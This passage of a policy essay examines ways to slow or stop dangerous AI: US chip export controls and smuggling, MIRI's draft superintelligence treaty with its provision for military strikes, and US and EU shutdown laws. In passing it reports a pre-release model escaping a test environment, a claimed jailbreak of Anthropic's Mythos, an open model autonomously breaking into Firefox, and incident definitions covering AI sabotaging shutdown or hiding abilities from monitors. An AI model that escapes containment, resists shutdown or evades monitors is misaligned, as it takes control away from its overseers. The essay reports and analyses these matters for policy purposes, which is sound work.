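The lag may soon grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need at least twice as long if it can no longer rent any chips abroad. Doubling the interval would raise Moonshot's average lag from five months to eight if each new model starts about two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did (it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights).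 A model's lag grows by a day for every day without a successor, so Moonshot's lag would range from two to eight months with a six-month interval and from two to fourteen with a twelve-month interval. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

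### Why the controls can't take all the credit

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China could buy any chip it wanted. The most awkward comparison for supporters of the controls is with Amazon, which faces no such limits. Its Ergo, the best downloadable model from an American company, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. A lag of several months is evidently possible without a chip shortage. Moonshot may have better researchers, or Amazon may care less about being first.

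The lag has not grown steadily as the controls tightened. By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and the more recent Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. This trend is only suggestive. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single set can compare models fairly over several years.

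The difference in hardware is much larger than the difference in models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. They also report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the computing power is roughly two years behind:

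$$\frac{\ln 7.2}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.2 \text{ years.}$$

This calculation is crude, since America's chips are divided among several rival companies, which use many of them to serve customers. Still, two years is much longer than three to seven months. Either chips matter less than the designers of the controls assumed, or Chinese developers have been getting around the controls, and probably both are true.

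### Where the controls leak

Some chips reach China illegally. In November 2026, Fortune was still reporting on the aftermath of a $2.5 billion smuggling scandal. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how uncertain the estimate is. 140,000 chips would be enough for a large training run, but they would provide far less computing power than the million H100s' worth that Chinese developers could rent legally.

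Distillation may have mattered more than smuggling. It lets a developer use much less computing than the original model needed, and export rules on chips don't restrict it. American companies have begun to block it themselves. The Business Times reports that safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese development and contributed to Z.AI missing its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on renting could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the government's rule and how much to the companies' safeguards.

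A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. That is Z.AI's own comparison, but DeepSeek had already shown in 2025 how much a laboratory could do with less hardware than its American competitors.

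China's own chips are the slowest of these routes. Huawei makes a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye reckon that its flagship has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips provide about 25 times less computing power in total than Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. The controls seem to work best here, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Chinese replacements will probably not arrive until after 2030. Huawei compensates by wiring thousands of weaker chips together. But *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American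 one.

### Weights that nobody can take back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, chip controls can do little about that model. Training it may take tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, and they can be anywhere. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services have become a platform for spreading Chinese models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have kept American companies from using the models openly, but could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

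Trailing models can be dangerous too. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it for attacks like these, whatever BIS decides about the next chip shipment to China. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes October 2026, which saw a run of critical vulnerabilities, as the time when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise.

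The best downloadable models are six or seven months behind the best closed ones. Even if the controls can't make that gap permanent, it is valuable because defenders can use the stronger models to find and repair flaws before everyone has a tool for exploiting them. A delay in training could also give people more time to prevent loss of control, but it wouldn't help against models whose weights were already public.

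### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is hard to detect because BIS mostly relies on paperwork after a chip leaves the factory. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would require advanced chips for export to carry a means of verifying their location. One method uses the chip's response time instead of a satellite receiver. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip is at most $100t$ kilometres from the server.

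Suppose a company says that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from them in five milliseconds. The chips must be within 500 kilometres of the server, which rules out China, since a reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply would not prove that the chips were elsewhere, because networks also cause delays, but a chip that never replied quickly would warrant a physical inspection.

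The method depends on the secret key staying secret, and a smuggler could keep chips off the internet altogether, though an exporter would notice that they had stopped responding. More fundamentally, the check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Chips in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents through a shell company would pass every time. Location checks and the November rule therefore address different ways around the controls, and neither is very effective without the other. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

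### Choosing by country

The controls are a poor way to stop reckless developers because they don't target recklessness. Licensing officials consider where the customer's parent company is based, how powerful the chips are and what they will be used for. The conditions for selling H200s include tests of the chips and checks on the buyer, but they don't cover how carefully the buyer develops AI. A cautious Chinese laboratory therefore has as much trouble getting chips as a careless one, while the controls don't stop careless American laboratories from buying them. Limiting American companies requires domestic law, and limiting developers in every country requires a treaty.

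Suppose, using invented figures, that one American and one Chinese developer each has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of control, so that the chance of at least one failure is 19 percent. If chip controls slow the Chinese developer and halve its risk, the total falls only to 14.5 percent. If the American developer then feels safely ahead, takes more care and halves its own risk, the total falls to about 10 percent. But if it sees a chance to win outright and hurries, raising its risk to 15 percent, the total rises to just over 19 percent, slightly more than without the controls.

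The other problem is timing, because the controls govern the next chips a developer gets and do little about those it already has. When BIS clarified its rules in May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using chips that had slipped through the controls. The threat against operators who ignore the November rule is that they may be unable to buy more. The controls can slow a project over years, but they would be useless against one that was weeks from finishing a dangerous model.

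### Buying time or feeding the race

Supporters can reasonably say that the alternatives are worse. Restricting its own exporters is an ordinary use of a government's authority, and nobody dies if it turns out to be a mistake. The controls have probably meant fewer developers at the frontier, which makes an agreement among them easier to imagine. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Governments would need the same licensing offices, customer checks and location tests to enforce any international limit on compute.

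The case against the controls is that they make both sides hurry. They give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and Huawei brought its plans forward in September 2026. If China catches up in the 2030s, the United States will lose its best peaceful means of stopping a Chinese project. A country that expects to fall behind may also become more willing to use sabotage or force, which is the commitment problem again. The lead is only worth having if someone uses it to be careful. With Kimi three months behind, an American company that paused for six months would expect to be overtaken, which gives it an excuse not to pause.

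China has retaliated, but so far only economically. On 9 October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met, China agreed to suspend these controls in exchange for a one-year suspension of an American rule that extended export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. When BIS published the rule on renting, China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Escalation is therefore a real risk, but the two governments have shown that they can negotiate a de-escalation, which would be much harder after a missile strike.

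This bargaining makes the controls less dependable as a safety measure, partly because chips sold while relations are good will keep working if relations worsen. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between using the controls to bargain with China and enforcing them robustly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A government that allows H200 sales in January and closes the cloud loophole in November is already on such a path.

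China is also planning controls. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites and apps. China says it aims to prevent misuse, but the proposal also looks like another move in the AI race. It could still do some unintended good, because developers would need a simplified licence for open-source exports of restricted technology, unless the technology was already public. That would give a Chinese official the chance to stop a dangerous model before its weights were public, which American chip controls cannot do.

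## A draft treaty that bans superintelligence and allows force

A treaty could hold developers in every country to the same limit, unlike American chip controls. The most detailed plan for one is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until people know how to build it safely. The draft sets its limits early in AI development, as Abecassis wanted MAIM to do, by restricting chips and large training runs.

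### What the draft would forbid

Any country could join, but only the United States and China would at first sit on the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Both would have to consent to the Council's decisions. A technical body under the Council would keep the limits up to date and coordinate monitoring.

The limits on training count floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

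| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above $10^{23}$ | Banned |

The ceiling is about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

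The rules on chips make the training limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the training ceiling. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 47 times that size. Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters, and would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

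Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Chips that are training a model exchange much more data than chips that are running one, so inspectors could require network cables too slow for training. If they still couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Limits on computing power would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft therefore also bans some research, including work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical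 staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. Whistleblowers could claim asylum for themselves and their families.

A member that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The two governments would still have their own spies, and monitors at each other's declared sites, but either could block the one procedure designed to find an undeclared site.

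### From an article in Time to Article XII

The idea of using force to uphold such limits became widely known in March 2023, when Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Hundreds of researchers and executives had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted governments to track every AI chip, cap the size of training runs and lower the cap as algorithms improved, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

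Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's technical governance team put a preliminary treaty on the book's website as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November draft sets out a legal procedure for airstrikes and other measures, which Article XII calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues keep the nuclear comparison in a footnote, where they rate a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

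A member could take a Protective Action if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or was about to try. The target could be another member, a country that had never joined, a country that had left or a private group. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member taking it would have to explain publicly what the target was and what would end the attack. Article XII rules out annexation and regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

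No member would need permission before acting. The Council would review the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not rule against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

Arms control treaties usually leave the possibility of force implicit. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for writing it down. Deterrence is central to their plan, and it works better if everyone knows what to expect. A written clause can also include safeguards against abuse, whereas a government acting on an unwritten understanding can claim that it permits almost anything. Both reasons seem sound, but an explicit clause also gives a government that wants to attack a rival a respectable justification.

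A member could withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it would remain a possible target afterwards. Scher and colleagues had North Korea in mind, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### A country that hasn't signed

Suppose a government that never joined the treaty gathers 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, in a disused factory. Members may not sell AI chips to outsiders without approval, so the government has bought them from smugglers. The cluster has 625 times as many chips as the treaty allows without monitoring, but Scher and colleagues think it is close to the smallest that intelligence services could probably locate. The chips need about seven megawatts, which might not look unusual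 at an industrial site. The first clue might be a gap in a distributor's sales records or a tip from a technician.

The Council would next demand an explanation. It could also offer membership, which would let the government keep its chips if they were monitored. But the Council could not insist on an inspection, because only members have agreed to admit inspectors. A member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but the draft sets no deadline for non-members.

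If the government refuses, sanctions follow. How long the coalition can wait for them to work depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes, which nobody knows. Running at half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level at which they expected danger, so passing it need not be alarming on its own. If a dangerous model took $10^{27}$ operations (an invented figure), the same chips would need more than three years, and sanctions would have a fair chance of working in time. With 100,000 chips the run would take about four months, and sanctions rarely work that fast.

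As a last resort, a member could sabotage the factory's computers or bomb the building. It would first need more evidence than the presence of chips. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. In a member country, inspectors could settle whether the chips were training anything or just running a downloaded model for hospitals, but in a non-member, where force is most likely, the coalition would have to guess. The promise not to retaliate wouldn't help much there, since the country under attack and any allies outside the coalition never made it.

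### Whether a training run could count as an attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace.

Scher and colleagues rely on the first exception, arguing that threats from superintelligence could be so large and fast that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Some lawyers reject any self-defence before an attack has begun. Those who accept it usually cite the dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. A British force crossed the border in 1837 and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice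 of means, and no moment for deliberation".

The best argument for counting a training run as imminent is that Webster's rule is meant to stop states from using force while they can still defend themselves later. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it is running, the last chance to act may come months before any harm. American and British government lawyers have argued similarly that a terrorist attack can be imminent before anyone knows its date if there may be no other opportunity to prevent it. Abecassis and others at MIRI also describe the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat, which fits the language of self-defence better than that of law enforcement.

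Under current law, the case against a claim of self-defence is stronger. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the harm depends on several uncertain steps: the run has to produce a superintelligence, the superintelligence has to have the wrong aims, and the developer has to lose control of it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. That risk is appalling, but it is far from an imminent attack. A run that lasts for months leaves time to deliberate, and states that have not yet tried sanctions still have an alternative to force. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

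In 1967 British aircraft bombed the Torrey Canyon, a wrecked tanker, and set fire to its oil to reduce the pollution of Britain's coast. No government protested. The ship was dangerous but not hostile, and lawyers treat the bombing as a case of necessity, which is a separate defence from self-defence. But the ship was abandoned and outside any country's territory, and necessity does not excuse an act of aggression against another state.

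A treaty can't remove the problem for countries that don't join, because treaties bind only the states that agree to them, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Article XII might be an unlawful threat against non-members. It has a stronger legal basis against members, because they have consented to it. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But a government whose data centre is about to be bombed will probably say it no longer consents, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier signature would be enough to make the attack lawful.

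The Security Council offers a sounder legal route, because it can act against a threat to the peace before an armed attack. A coalition led by the United States and China would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the other permanent members, Russia, France and Britain. The Council's authorisation could make a strike on the disused factory lawful. But the Council could never authorise a strike on the United States or China, where the leading developers are, because the target country would veto it.

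Legitimacy also depends on who makes the rules. Under the draft, the Council could amend the agreement for everyone by consensus, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can act quickly and reflects the actual distribution of power. The NPT privileged five countries and still attracted 191 members, so unequal terms don't necessarily keep countries from joining. But by joining this agreement, India or Brazil would let the United States and China rewrite its obligations and would accept that either might bomb it for breaking them.

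### Checking compliance

Arms control has a mixed record, but a better one than sceptics often suppose. CNAS (2022) contrasts the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has worked remarkably well, with failed attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Nuclear inspection is now routine, and according to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Four countries have still acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, which most people would call a fairly good result for a treaty in force since 1970. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, a ban on superintelligence with the same failure rate would be catastrophic.

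The difficulty of finding a cluster depends mostly on its size. The appendix to the draft sets out how long each size would take to reach the training ceiling, and when the coalition could expect to have registered all such clusters:

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
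| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable is sensible, because the clusters that are hardest to find are also the slowest. But it fits poorly with the legal deadline of 120 days, which Scher and colleagues evidently don't expect the smallest clusters to meet. It also depends on nobody having a large hidden stock of chips. They estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a government could secretly assemble some of those into a cluster. The location checks that Congress has considered would help mainly with new chips.

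Governments also have to want inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses the episode to show that governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, whatever instruments they have.

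He thinks AI makes this bargain harder. The clusters that train commercial models may also do intelligence or military work, so an inspector who checks a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will restrict access. The other side then has more doubts and asks to see more, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily end the cycle, because analysts can use the same technology to extract secrets from harmless-looking data. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites to make the agreement easier to accept, but those are also the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

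### When smaller runs become dangerous

The ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations will not always mean the same thing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the research ban failed completely and this rate continued, a run just under the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ would match today's largest permitted run after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years.}$$

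Sixteen H100s now need two years to reach the ceiling, but by then they could train an equally capable model in about a week. The technical body could lower the limits, but it would soon be policing ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable. They therefore see the research ban as essential. It is also the hardest part to verify, because a few people with a new idea don't need a data centre until they want to test it on a large scale.

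The draft has another gap, according to Daley, because a developer can get new abilities from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run. The draft restricts training much more tightly than use because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption now looks weak, since by November 2026 the British government thought that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. A treaty signed now would probably also have to require monitoring of what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues admit would be more invasive and might be impossible.

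### Who would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, but they expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. They argue for a joint halt because they think stopping alone achieves little. An American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

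The country leading in AI development would give up the most under the treaty. Daley observes that a leading country that expects a lasting advantage has no reason to share even a warning of its progress, let alone stop. That changes if the country thinks it would lose control of what it built, so the treaty's prospects depend heavily on whether governments come to share MIRI's view of the technology.

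NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, rejects counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapon. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one between industrial bases competing for chips, factories, talent and energy. This fairly describes why governments want AI. It weakens the case for the draft less than it seems to, because the draft caps chips and training runs, which officials can count, and leaves most uses alone. But the objection explains why a government would see the cap as such a large sacrifice, since the same chips serve its economy and its army.

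Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites.

### Diplomacy in 2026

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States has since become somewhat more willing to discuss AI's risks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

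The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but it is less like MIRI's proposal than the name suggests. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The Chinese version of the agreement refers simply to AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel.

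Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. The second stage includes secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The announced terms don't include the disclosures or the advance notice. Negotiations on a training limit come in the third stage and the treaty itself in the fourth. A secure channel could be useful long before then. A government that suspected a dangerous project could ask about it before deciding to attack, and one that had lost control of a system could warn the other.

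Britain is working on a broader but much weaker agreement. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, outlines the compact's four principles, which are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. The outline does not limit computing or provide for the use of force.

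At this pace a treaty like MIRI's is probably years away. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed to ban them all, and that there won't be as much time with AI. A serious accident could make governments hurry, and they would have a draft to start from. The Manchester Compact has a better chance of early agreement because it requires less. If a company ignored the compact's principles, that company's own government would be responsible for stopping it.

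## Stopping a company at home: bans, shutdown orders and lawsuits

A government can stop a company on its own territory by sending inspectors, imposing fines, going to court or arresting executives, none of which is likely to start a war. The difficulty is acting early enough. American law matters most because nearly all the leading developers outside China are American, but that law gives officials few powers to act before a model has done harm.

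### Banning a system before anyone builds it

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

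The threshold for the pause is ten times MIRI's proposed ceiling but still low by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach it within a few days, so the pause would stop every frontier training run in the country.

The permanent ban would be harder to apply. Stan describes two definitions of superintelligence in the bill: a system that beats people at most mental tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, required only that a system match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already do. Casar also wants to ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Today's models can deceive people to some extent,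 so the department would have to decide how capable of deception a system must be before the ban applies.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Prison may be the stronger deterrent, because executives can't shift a prison term to shareholders or insurers.

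The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

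### Powers over a finished model

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to take a dangerous model off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

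Most frontier developers, though, are based outside the EU. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but it can't stop the company from training the model in Texas. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they largely don't cover a system that an American laboratory uses only internally.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, relies on disclosure. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't let any official halt a model. Developers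 must report a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but they may not have to report an escape that hurts nobody.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

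| Law | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The company's documents, the Commission's own tests, warnings from a scientific panel | No fixed timetable for withdrawing a model |
| California's SB 53 | The company; the attorney general can sue over violations | The company's own reports | 15 days to report an incident, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
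| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the intelligence director | A finding that an incident has occurred | The order applies at once, and an appeal does not suspend it |

Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident could be a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, or about $7 billion a year.

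The bill's text has gaps that its supporters don't mention. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk". Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days, so a company that noticed a similar attack as it began could lawfully wait until twelve days after it ended to tell the government.

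The Act might not even have covered that attack, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for passing it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the system as a pre-release model that escaped a test environment. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the model has escaped. The Act also covers only companies that sell access to their AI and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A well-funded start-up that was building superintelligence but had sold nothing would be exempt unless the Secretary changed the definition of a covered company, which the bill allows.

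Other proposals would have outsiders examine models earlier. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that, on the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by accredited outsiders. Either proposal would give officials evidence to act on before an accident.

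### The order that took two models offline

The American government has already made a company withdraw two models, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls now applied to the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreigners from using them, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) says it did so late the same day.

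An official told reporters that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) adds that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

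This shows that a government can take a model away from its users within hours if the company cooperates and holds the only weights. It is a less useful precedent for a loss of control, because the worry was that people would misuse the models for hacking, and a ban on foreign users left Anthropic's American staff free to keep running them.

The order also shows how someone could abuse such a power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish it. The government also acted on another company's claim. A competitor could make a similar claim to get a rival's product off the market, and a president could use one to punish a company that had criticised the government.

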